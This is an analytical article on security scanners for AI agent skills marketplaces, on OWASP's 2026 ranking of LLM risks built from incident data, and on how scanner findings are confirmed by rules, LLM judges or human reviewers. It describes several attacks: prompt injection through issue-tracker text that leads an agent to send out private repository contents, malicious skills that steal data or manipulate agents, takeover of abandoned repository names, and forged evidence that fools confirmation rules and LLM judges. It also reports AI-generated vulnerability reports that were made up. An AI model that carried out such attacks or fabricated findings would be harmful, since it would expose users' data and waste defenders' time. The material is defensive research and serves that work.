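Scanners also disagree on Skills.sh, another marketplace, where Holzbauer compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. The marketplace itself uses three of them, from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. The other two were Cisco's scanner and an analysis that the researchers built on GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
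| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

Only 33 skills, or 0.12 per cent, had flags from all five scanners. That number can't exceed the total from the scanner that flagged the fewest skills, and Socket's flagged less than 4 per cent of those it examined on the marketplace. But this doesn't fully explain the limited overlap, since 72 per cent of the 8,402 skills with at least one flag had only one.

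Holzbauer's team also show that combining results carelessly can inflate them. On Skills.sh, 19 per cent of skills had a flag from at least one of the marketplace's scanners. The share rose to 46 per cent when the researchers counted a whole repository as malicious if any skill in it had a flag, because a repository with many skills has more chances to set off a scanner. For repositories with widely installed skills, the share was 61 per cent.

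They addressed this by looking at evidence that the scanners ignore. Most skills on Skills.sh come from a GitHub repository that also contains documentation and other code, which can explain behaviour that seems odd in isolation. For example, a skill that reads database passwords is less surprising inside a database project.

The researchers started with skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and that their own GPT-5.3 analysis had also flagged. Some of these skills appear in several repositories, so the researchers counted each pairing of a skill with a repository, which gave 8,153 pairs. They sampled 3,000 pairs and could copy the repository for 2,887. They then used a language model to assess whether the skill's subject and code fitted the project, whether the documentation supported it, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. They combined this assessment with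 the project's age, activity and popularity into a score.

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52 per cent) remained suspicious. Two scanners had already flagged all 2,887 pairs, so this percentage is not a base rate for malicious skills among the 238,180 that the team collected. If the same proportion held for all 8,153 flagged pairs, about 42 would remain suspicious. These figures exclude ClawHub's skills, because ClawHub stores skills itself and they had no GitHub repository to compare with.

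The result is good evidence that many alerts have an innocent explanation, but the method has a serious gap because it would miss a harmful skill planted in an otherwise respectable project. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill fitted its repository and the repository looked suspicious. A planted skill might instead fit its repository badly. The researchers found 121 pairs with a very low overall score, a sign of a poor fit or an immature project, but did not count them as suspicious.

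Fitting the project is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. A skill that forecasts the weather and steals passwords would still match the subject of a weather project. About 72 per cent of the skills matched the subject of their repository at least moderately, but under 39 per cent had at least moderately similar code. To save money, the study gave the language model at most three code files from each repository and 100 lines of each, so the model could easily have missed harmful code elsewhere.

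Two researchers checked the method by hand on 20 repositories drawn at random from the flagged set. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the claim that most of the alerts were false, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of harmful repositories as high as 18 per cent. The check also cannot show whether the method picks out the right repositories, because at a rate of 0.52 per cent, a random sample of 20 would most likely contain no suspicious ones.

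Context can also change after the check. Skills.sh links to GitHub repositories instead of keeping its own copies. If a developer changes account name, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and create a new repository at the old address. The marketplace would then deliver the stranger's files under a listing that people already trust. Holzbauer's team found seven repositories, containing 121 skills, that were vulnerable to this kind of takeover. Users had downloaded one of those skills 2,032 times. The team registered the abandoned names so nobody else could use them, and informed the marketplaces.

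A good context score given before a takeover would reflect the previous owner's work. As with the agent plugins in Plugin4Shell, each judgement has to apply to an exact version, and the marketplace has to deliver that version. ClawHub reduces this risk by distributing the files itself, but reviewers there often have less surrounding code to judge from.

### Heavy over-reporting and real misses

These studies can both be right, even though their conclusions seem to conflict, because they count different things. Holzbauer's team conclude that scanners greatly exaggerate the danger, while Xiong and Zhang found that people would have flagged a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

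| Study | What counts as positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | ClawScan advises a review before anyone trusts the skill ("suspicious") | 37.8% of 67,453 skills |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawScan rates the skill malicious | 0.3% of 67,453 skills |
| Xiong and Zhang | Two people see a definite concern that warrants review | about 39% of a pool of 276 skills |
| Holzbauer | The repository around a flagged skill looks suspicious | 0.52% of 2,887 flagged pairs |

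Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills. A careful person would want to review 3,000 of them, including 30 that are malicious. A scanner flags 3,000 skills, of which 2,000 are worth reviewing, including 20 that are malicious. Two thirds of its alerts are useful to someone looking for careless or badly explained skills, but 2,980 of the 3,000 are false alarms for someone looking for malware. The scanner also misses 1,000 skills worth reviewing, including ten malicious ones.

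Yang and colleagues offer clearer labels that separate what a skill's author intended from the harm the skill could do. A skill is malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, and suspicious if the intention is unclear. If the intention is legitimate, the skill is risky when it could still cause harm and benign when it could not. Under this scheme, document-screener would be risky if a stranger's file name could reach the shell unchecked, and benign if it turned out to handle both file names and its key safely.

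When Yang's team applied the labels to the 157 skills that the study of 98,380 skills had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95 and considered 34 of the others benign. They may have been wrong about some, since intent is hard to judge from files. But researchers who read the skills closely disagreed on more than a third of them, so a registry should expect disputes about its own malicious verdicts.

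Yang's tests also show that loose definitions do not explain all the misses. The tests ran ClawHub's static rules on skills labelled malicious or benign and counted only the verdict "malicious" as a detection. The rules flagged none of the 591 benign skills, but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones, or 7.4 per cent. A lower threshold would have caught very few of the other 820, because the rules had found the malicious content and rated it too low in only 10 of them. Usually the rules had no pattern that matched the harmful code, or the harm was in an ordinary-language instruction.

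Scanners also miss harmful skills outside tests. Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and two manipulated the agent for the author's financial gain. The fifth got past both ClawScan and VirusTotal because of its size, so it belonged in the "unknown" group until someone examined it.

A registry can avoid some of this confusion by publishing more than one value for each skill. OpenClaw now shows a risk level, which describes how much a skill could do, and a separate audit status, which indicates how the user should respond. The statuses are pass, review, warn and malicious, plus two for audits that are pending or have failed. A skill that publishes articles from the user's account might have medium risk and the status "review" without anyone suspecting its author. But the separation is incomplete, because a high risk level can mean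 powerful access, severe findings or signs of malice, and the user still has to read the findings to learn which.

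## Sorting reported AI incidents into risk categories

Incident databases hold reports of flaws and harms that someone has already found, whereas registry scanners assess what a skill might do. Someone must also sort these reports into risk categories, and the sorting can affect which risk looks most common. OWASP used incident reports for the first time in the 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks. Practitioners had voted prompt injection the most important risk, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP found that raw incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten.

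Lambros and Wilson (2026), the list's two leaders, describe the analysis in detail in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They call their work exploratory and separate from the official release. They are assessing their own list, but they publish enough figures for readers to check much of the reasoning.

### How the project labelled 6,639 records

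The collection contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Of these, 6,297 come from three public databases of software flaws: CVE, the main international register; GitHub's security advisories; and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI.

In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". That description is too broad, because about 95 per cent of the labelled records come from databases that list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A flaw like EchoLeak would count as an incident even though it has no known victims.

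Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each classified every record into one of 20 candidate categories or as "out of scope". The categories were the ten entries from the 2025 list, six new risks and four narrower risks that OWASP later counted under one of the ten.

To check the models, a reviewer labelled 1,200 records from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. Based on these labels and 323 further checks, precision was 93 per cent for prompt injection and for supply chain risks, but only 31 per cent for hidden context exposure. The models often confused hidden context exposure with prompt injection, and many real cases involve both.

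Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for these errors. Their statistical model also tracks uncertainty, but the basic correction follows from the definitions of precision and recall:

True number ≈ number labelled × precision / recall

If the models labelled 200 records as prompt injection, with a precision of 93 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, the estimate would be 200 × 0.93 / 0.5, or 372. (Lambros and Wilson write in one place that low precision leads to a large upward correction. By this formula it lowers the estimate, and only low recall raises it.)

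The correction is least reliable for the AIAAIC reports. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall on these reports and assumed it was about 1 per cent. They also had no measurement of precision there and assumed it averaged one half. With these values, the formula counts each labelled report as about 50 incidents. Misinformation ranked second by incidents mainly because of AIAAIC reports, so its position may depend heavily on these assumptions.

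The models put 2,394 records out of scope. At least 2,052 of these must come from the vulnerability databases, since AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, and many are probably ordinary bugs in software whose description mentions AI. Lambros and Wilson describe the out-of-scope records as real AI harms that involve no flaw in a language model, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people, but that can't be true of most of them.

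Elsewhere, the paper describes the classifier behind the 2026 ranking as never choosing "out of scope", which is hard to reconcile with the 2,394. If the classifier did put every record into a category, irrelevant records would have inflated the categories it favoured: sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal safety bypass (attacks through images, video or sound).

Lambros and Wilson argue that the order still holds. The classifier's ranking correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the human labels, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence for the order as a whole but weaker evidence for any one entry's position. Swapping two entries seven places apart in a list of 20 would still leave a correlation of 0.93. Four other classifiers also failed to improve on the ranking, but three of them appear to be the models that did the original labelling, and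 all four date from 2024 or 2025.

### How the vote and the incidents combined

About 29 practitioners scored the 20 candidates for importance. ReversingLabs and Invicti mention the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that number may refer to everyone who has contributed to the list.

OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement, but did want a wide gap to move an entry. The vote alone determined the positions of three of the ten published entries (data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption) because recall for them could not be estimated from the records.

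The table shows the five candidates whose ranks by vote and by incidents differed most. The last column is a weighted average of the two ranks.

| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents (90% interval) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | 3.75 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) | 7 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 (6–20) | 9.25 |
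| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | 10.25 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 | 8 (3–15) | 14.75 |

On these figures, misinformation would overtake prompt injection only if the incidents carried at least about 55 per cent of the weight. OWASP's method combines standardised scores rather than ranks, but Lambros and Wilson report that the two approaches give nearly the same order. The main exception is first place, where using ranks puts sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection.

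Prompt injection may also matter more than its twelfth place suggests. The data are compatible with any rank from 4 to 18, and the 20 candidates include narrow risks that OWASP later merged into broader entries. One of these, cross-modal safety bypass, was ranked separately from prompt injection. Invicti reports that the published prompt injection entry now covers cross-modal attacks, so records of cross-modal safety bypass probably count towards prompt injection in the final list.

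The data could not have removed prompt injection from the list, because the weighting only reordered the ten entries carried over from 2025. Overall, the vote and the incidents agree weakly (Cohen's kappa 0.20, 90 per cent interval −0.16 to 0.57), and the agreement may be no better than chance.

### Do strong defences explain the gap?

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This is plausible, but Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That can't be inferred from the count, which would be just as low if attacks succeeded and nobody recognised them.

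Testing OWASP's explanation would require the number of attempted attacks and the number that defences stopped, and vulnerability databases hold neither. No earlier incident ranking exists that could show recorded injections falling as defences improved. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That fits poorly with OWASP's explanation, unless defences outside the model compensate.

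The count for a risk category can also rise because more researchers look for it. Vulnerability databases contain what researchers find and disclose, and many researchers look for prompt injection. Attackers may also try prompt injection less often than practitioners fear. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million items on GitHub and found only 43 attacks.

Reports may also describe the result and omit the cause. A company may discover that files have leaked without learning that a planted instruction caused the leak. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of AI agents, also found that misinformation was the most common hazard. This supports misinformation's high position in OWASP's data, but a false answer that users can see is easier to report than a hidden instruction that may leave no trace they would notice.

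Lambros and Wilson's correction can't recover a cause that the incident report omits, because their reviewer worked from the same text as the models. If a report describes only a leak, the reviewer and the models will both label it data exposure, and the label will count as correct.

The choice of databases probably matters too. Vulnerability databases are built to record flaws in particular products, preferably with a list of affected versions, so a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions fits them badly. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 100 GitHub advisories and assigned 44 to supply chain risks, the broadest category. The OWASP category and CWE code that appeared together most often were supply chain and operating-system command injection, an old kind of software flaw. Prompt injection mostly appeared alongside command injection and cross-site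 scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser.

### One event with several correct labels

The classifier's instructions may also have hidden some injections by requiring each model to choose a single category. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes a relevant example from OWASP's prompt injection entry. An attacker posts text in an issue tracker, where people report problems with a project. A user's model reads the text and uses the user's access rights to send out the contents of code repositories that the attacker could not reach directly.

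This incident is prompt injection if labelled by cause and data exposure if labelled by result. A reviewer deciding what to repair might label it excessive agency if the model had more access than its task required. All three labels are correct, and OWASP's categories allow for this overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten risks in three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final effects at the centre, and one attack can pass through all three.

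When more than one label fits an event, a majority vote can make the less common label even rarer. Suppose prompt injection and data exposure both fit, and each of three models independently assigns prompt injection 30 per cent of the time. Prompt injection will then win the majority vote only about 22 per cent of the time. Real models tend to assign similar labels, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

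Lambros and Wilson also applied their classification to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and it reproduced only 26 per cent of the labels. This low agreement suggests that the two groups use the categories differently, although Lambros and Wilson call it modest corroboration.

An imaginary database of 100 reports shows how much the labelling rule can matter. In 30 reports, planted text makes an agent send out private files, and in 10 it makes an agent run an attacker's command. Another 40 concern passwords that developers published by mistake, and the last 20 concern tools that pass unchecked outside input to the shell.

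| Label | One label, by cause where possible | One label, by result | All labels that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe command execution | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Data exposure | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Total labels | 100 | 100 | 140 |

Depending on the sorting rule, the same reports can put prompt injection in a tie for first place or leave it out entirely. When a report can have multiple labels, prompt injection occurs in 40 per cent of reports but makes up 29 per cent of labels, so anyone who publishes a percentage should state whether it is of reports or labels. Reviewers can also inflate every category by adding labels too freely. Recording cause and result in separate fields would keep the information with less of that risk.

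According to OWASP's published figures, most of its records come from vulnerability databases and neighbouring categories overlap, but the figures are not enough to work out how much either problem contributes to the 11-place gap between first and twelfth. OWASP could estimate the effect of giving each record only one label by allowing several labels on the 1,200 reviewed records and counting how many more fall under prompt injection. Comparing the share of prompt injection records in each database would give some idea of how much the sources affect the ranking.

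Neither test would show whether a low prompt injection count reflects strong defences or reports that omit the cause, because a blocked attack and an attack reported only as a leak both leave the count unchanged. To tell these apart, investigators would have to trace a sample of leaks to their causes, and the companies that run the systems would have to publish how many attempts they block.

### What a genai-incidents record contains

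A public dataset called genai-incidents has room for more than one category. Its documentation, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, lists the fields in each record. The issue-tracker event might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Links to the original report, and its identifiers in other databases |
| Kind of record | "research" for a demonstration, "real-world" for an actual attack |
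| Weakness codes | CWE-1427 (prompt injection), CWE-200 (data exposure) |
| Attack route | "prompt-injection" |
| Severity | "High" |
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 edition | LLM01 (prompt injection), LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure), LLM06 (excessive agency) |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI01 (agent goal hijack) |
| Other category lists | Codes from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and from a US government risk framework |

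The field for the OWASP LLM list can hold several categories, so the event would count under three of them. The attack route field holds only one value, but its options include both a cause, "prompt-injection", and a result, "data-exfiltration". Anyone counting incidents by attack route therefore has the same problem as OWASP's classifiers.

The dataset also defines "incident" broadly, to include real attacks, disclosed flaws, research demonstrations and detailed findings from red teams, who attack systems to test them. It has an entry for each test in garak, NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner for language models. A search for prompt injection can therefore return test methods alongside actual attacks, so anyone measuring how often attacks happen has to filter by the kind of record first.

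When several sources describe the same event, the dataset's software merges their records, keeps all the labels and uses the highest severity rating. This avoids counting the event twice but preserves any wrong label from any one source. Widely reported events will tend to get more labels and higher severity ratings than obscure ones.

The dataset's announcement, also called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, gives its size as 7,725 records. That is close to OWASP's 7,714 but does not make them the same collection. Lambros and Wilson name four databases, whereas genai-incidents draws on dozens of sources, including company blogs and academic papers.

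Each record also has a quality rating of "curated", "reviewed" or "auto". Automatic labels deserve particular caution. MIT warns users of its own incident tracker that a language model assigned the categories from voluntary reports of uneven quality. The maintainers of genai-incidents ask contributors to leave a category field empty if unsure. An empty field may therefore mean that the contributor couldn't tell, so an analyst should count it as unknown.

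## Who or what can confirm a finding

OWASP's project leaders had a person check some of the incident records that their models had labelled. Anyone who runs a scanner must similarly choose, for each finding, whether to accept a program's result or pay a person to check it. Programs are far cheaper, and they are more reliable than people for some questions.

### The case for automatic confirmation

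A repeatable test shows that something happened, while a keyword match shows only that certain text is present. Anyone who doubts the test result can run the test again. For example, a live check can show that a provider accepts a key, and a monitor inside an MCP server can record outside text reaching the shell. With such results, reviewers no longer have to argue about what the code might do.

An LLM judge observes nothing itself, but it can read far more than people can. The judges that Canale (2026) tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost less than one US cent per alert. At that speed, one judge would read SkillScan's 12,847 candidate skills within a day, although a long skill would take longer than an alert.

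Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, gave seven language models the same evidence ten times, and each model's verdicts were 94 to 100 per cent consistent. A model that misjudges a skill once will probably misjudge it the same way next time, so running it again is a poor check on its accuracy.

### When an attacker can write the evidence

Fixed tests can be wrong too, and Fujiyama and Shamim studied whether an outsider could deliberately make them give wrong results. They examined a pipeline that looks for flaws in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The pipeline generates possible findings, has language models judge them, confirms some with fixed rules and measures the results. Only findings that pass these rules are labelled "confirmed by observation", while a model's opinion is recorded only as a probability.

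Many of these rules flag a finding based on the reply from the system under test. Someone who controls part of that reply can make a harmless system look vulnerable, which wastes reviewers' time and pushes real findings down the queue. False findings can also arise by accident. For example, a rule that matches words about passwords may fire on a statement that no password is present, much as a keyword scanner flags a skill that warns about injections.

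Of the pipeline's 15 confirmation rules, nine accepted forged evidence. The other six relied on something the attacker could not write, such as a random value that the tester had just created, a signal sent to the tester's own machine, or a separate look at what the server had stored. This difference also predicted the results for 16 rules from other modules: the 12 that looked forgeable were, and the other four held. (Fujiyama and Shamim widened the attacker's assumed powers after one wrong prediction. Under their original assumptions, 13 of the 16 predictions were right.)

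The weakness is common in one public collection of scanner templates, where 95.8 per cent of 12,203 confirmation rules read only what the scanned system sends. Fujiyama and Shamim constructed successful forgeries for 10,325 of the 10,925 rules they could evaluate. They worked from the written rules without contacting any live system, so the figures show that forgery is possible, not how often it happens.

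They also compared the pipeline's rules with language models.

| Method of confirmation | Findings confirmed, of those the original rules had confirmed | Forged evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed rules | 100% | 97% |
| Single judge that accepted the most forgeries | 97% | 29% |
| Single judge that accepted the fewest | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six judges | 55% | 6% |
| Original rules or judges, whichever confirms | 100% | 99% |
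| Stricter rules, which need protected or corroborating evidence | 18% | 0% |

The middle column measures each method against the list of positives supplied by the original rules, which therefore score 100 per cent by construction. A judge that rejected one of their findings may have been right, so the column does not show how many real flaws each method finds. The judges in the table were small models that anyone can download, with at most 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do much better. In addition, 84 per cent of the test cases came from one application.

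The fixed rules were much easier to fool. An attacker typically had to control only about 2 per cent of the reply to fool them, compared with a median of 50 per cent for the judges. The finding with the most authoritative label was therefore the easiest to forge. Combining rules and judges made forgery slightly easier, because the combination accepted anything that either accepted.

The stricter rules stopped the forgeries but confirmed only 7 of the 39 findings in the full list. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore propose a third verdict, "escalate", which passes a doubtful finding to a person together with the test that would settle it, so that no finding is lost. They argue that this takes up analysts' time only during an attack, but their figures do not quite support that. Although harmless evidence caused no escalations unless someone had tampered with it, 32 of the 39 findings would go to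 a person. So would 97 per cent of the forged evidence, so an attacker could still keep reviewers busy.

None of this protects against a hostile scanned system, because that system receives the tester's secret values. A malicious skill poses a similar problem, because its author writes everything that a judge reads. The 0DIN demonstration showed that a machine's own record of what ran is better evidence than a program's output.

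### A judge that can ask for review

Canale tested language models on more ordinary work, sorting security alerts in a simulated company of 200 people. The simulation is based on what Google has published about its own systems. Detection programs combine weak signs of trouble into alerts. For each alert, the model receives up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as an employee's usual hours or whether an engineer is on call. Its answer has four parts:

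| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "malicious", "benign" or "needs_review" |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Evidence | The identifiers of the events it relied on |
| Summary | At most two sentences |

A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. Any other answer leaves the alert for an analyst, so the model never has to choose between "malicious" and "benign" when the evidence is weak. A program can use the event identifiers to check that the cited events exist, and an analyst can use them to go directly to those events.

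In one simulated two-day run, the models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. They also closed many alerts that showed part of a real attack.

| | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| The same, with a stricter rule for closing alerts | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
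| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

An attack counts as lost only if no alert about it remains. Even the newer model lost almost a third of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Neither model cited an event that did not exist, so a reviewer who checks only that the citations are genuine would miss these errors.

The stricter rule let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection programs had not rated the risk very high. The confidence threshold helps only if the model's confidence is higher when its answer is more likely to be right. Small models that Canale trained for the same task gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, which made the threshold useless.

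The best arrangement limited the model's control over what reached analysts. Improved detection programs found 127 attacks over three simulated periods, and fixed rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the other 25 attacks, but it missed 4 of 23 in three new periods.

That success came partly from attacks having more than one alert. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but in the first three periods every affected attack had another alert that stayed open. A skill registry may have no second alert, so a skill goes through if a judge clears it after one reading. Triaging alerts about employees and servers also differs from reading skills, so these error rates do not carry over directly. However, SkillScan's judge made the same kind of mistake when it dismissed vulnerable skills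 that the rules had caught.

### What a human reviewer adds

Tests and judges help establish what a program does, but whether that is a security problem often depends on facts outside the program. Suppose a test shows that document-screener, the imaginary skill from earlier, uploads a copy of each document it checks. If the skill is described as keeping all documents on the user's computer, the upload is a leak. If the user has signed up for an online checking service, the upload is how the service works. And if the user is an employee who had no right to share the documents, the employer has a data exposure even though the skill worked as described.

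A reviewer can check purpose, disclosure and authorisation by reading the description or asking the people involved. Judging whether harm is plausible is harder, and that judgement decided most of the findings in a recent case involving curl, a free program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and is still one of its lead developers, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports came with reproducers, small tests that trigger the reported problem.

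| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it reported. But 41 of the 45 findings described something that needed fixing. The scanner's precision was 91 per cent for bugs and 11 per cent for vulnerabilities. A reproducer is strong evidence that a program misbehaves, but it doesn't show whether anyone would ever use the program that way.

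In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains why so many accurate reports fail this test. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the failure would occur every time and a developer would notice it at once.

Such judgements can be wrong, because nobody knows how every installation uses curl. Someone from HAProxy, another open-source project, commented on Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that a harmless bug can stay in the code for years until a new feature makes it exploitable. The maintainers also have a reason not to classify a bug as a vulnerability, since each confirmed vulnerability means an advisory and more work. They had recently raised their threshold for low severity, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.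 Still, they treat the bugs as things to fix and publish their reasoning where anyone can object.

### SkillScan's labelling procedure and its cost

The procedure for labelling SkillScan's 200 test skills is a good model of careful human review. Two security researchers with experience of penetration testing (attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses) read every skill independently. Liu and colleagues gave them written definitions of 14 risky patterns but did not show them SkillScan's results. For each skill, the reviewers recorded whether it was vulnerable, which categories applied and which passages supported the decision. This took 15 to 30 minutes per skill, and longer for skills with scripts.

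Before any discussion, two researchers' labels reached a kappa of 0.83 on whether a skill was vulnerable and 0.79 on the category. A third researcher helped them settle 34 disagreements, most of which concerned code that could be either a legitimate function or a way to attack.

The 34 cases probably include disagreements about categories. If each reviewer flagged about 63 of the 200 skills, as in the final labels, the reviewers would agree by chance on about 57 per cent of skills. A kappa of 0.83 then implies that they agreed on about 93 per cent, which leaves roughly 15 disagreements. If they had disagreed about whether a skill was vulnerable in all 34 cases, kappa would have been about 0.61.

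Both reviewers also worked from the list of patterns that SkillScan is based on, so the reviewers and the scanner could all have missed a danger that was not on the list. Hiding the scanner's output from the reviewers does not solve that problem, but adding a category for "dangerous in some other way" might help.

The two reviewers needed between 100 and 200 hours for the 200 skills, not counting the discussions. Extending the procedure to every candidate would take far longer:

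12,847 × 15 minutes ≈ 3,200 hours

12,847 × 30 minutes ≈ 6,400 hours

That is roughly two to four years of full-time work for one reviewer, and adding a second independent reviewer would double the total work. A registry that received 1,000 new skills a day would need 31 to 63 people reading eight hours a day to review each skill once.

### Reading the right findings

Ranking saves the most time. SkillScan rated about 1,600 skills as high severity, and one reviewer could read those in 400 to 800 hours, an eighth of the time needed to read all the candidates. The share of attacks a team finds this way depends on the ranking method. In Canale's simulation, a team that opened only the ten highest-ranked cases each day found 46 per cent of the attacks with the best method tested, but 21 and 25 per cent with two others.

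When the same script appears in several skills, a reviewer needs to read it only once, but still needs to check its purpose in each skill because that may differ. Liu and colleagues removed 34,956 of the 54,980 scripts they collected because of this kind of duplication.

Ranking the flagged items does not reveal what the scanner missed, because nobody reads the rest. Reviewers can estimate how much was missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged items. SkillScan left 23,006 skills unflagged, and reading 300 of them would take 75 to 150 hours. If none were dangerous, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 230 skills, but the registry would have an upper limit. Sampling is worth doing because the audit of 180 ClawHub skills found many concerns that every scanner had missed.

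The 23,006 unflagged skills include 4,721 candidates that an earlier stage of SkillScan had flagged but that later dropped out. The validation test suggests that real cases are more common among these candidates, so reviewers should sample them more heavily and correct for the oversampling when they calculate the total.

A verdict of "not enough evidence" also saves time, because it lets a reviewer stop after, say, 30 minutes without guessing. The verdict should name the missing evidence, such as a sandbox run or an answer from the author, so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. The registry still has to decide whether people may install the skill in the meantime. Someone also has to track how many cases pile up, because if reviewers give this verdict to every difficult skill, they only postpone the work.

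### Disagreement, fatigue and deference

Human labels are often less reliable than they look. Fujiyama and Shamim cite research that found that 20 to 71 per cent of labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. They prepared 50 of their own cases for two experts to label without seeing the pipeline's conclusions, but the experts had not finished when the paper appeared.

People who have dismissed many false alarms pay less attention to the next alert, an effect called alert fatigue. Fujiyama and Shamim also cite research in which security analysts said that most of their alerts were false and that checking them took up most of their work. In other studies, developers gave up on code scanners that raised too many false alarms. Alerts that are nearly always harmless, such as those about skills using their own keys, make alert fatigue especially likely.

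The opposite error is to trust the machine too much. According to research that Fujiyama and Shamim summarise, people accept automated answers more readily when they come with an explanation, whether or not the answers are right. People also follow confident answers more often than equally accurate cautious ones. If this holds for security analysts, they could be less likely to check a finding labelled "confirmed by observation". Fujiyama and Shamim designed an experiment to test this but did not yet have enough suitable cases to run it, so the size of the effect in security work is still unknown.

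The same research suggests that making people think before they accept the machine's answer would help. SkillScan's reviewers had to judge for themselves because they never saw its verdicts. Hiding everything would waste time in daily work, since the reviewer needs to know which line caused the alert. A registry could show that line and the lines around it, and reveal the scanner's severity rating and verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

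### What unfounded reports cost curl

Curl's experience gives an idea of the harm done when too many reports need a person to check them. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes. The scheme worked well for years. In *Tag Archives*, a page that collects curl's announcements about HackerOne, Stenberg says that by January 2026 it had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

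Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report of a vulnerability that does not exist. A slide in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) debunks one such report, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5 per cent described genuine vulnerabilities.

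Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team assessed each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. One in 20 reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours on assessment for each vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Obvious fabrications were only part of the problem. By late November 2025, curl had received 140 reports that year and classed 28 of them as slop, as Stenberg (2025) reported in *Daniel's week*, a weekly update. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was still below 6 per cent. Stenberg suspected that many of the other reporters had also relied on AI and had honestly believed its conclusions. (His posts differ slightly on the earlier rate. The weekly update puts it at almost 13 per cent for 2024, while later posts say 15 per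 cent or more.)

Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub's system proved unsuitable, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the payments. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The end of the payments may not explain this, because AI tools were improving during the same months and the number of reports soon rose again. Curl may also have been unusual at first. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in 2025 for other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node.

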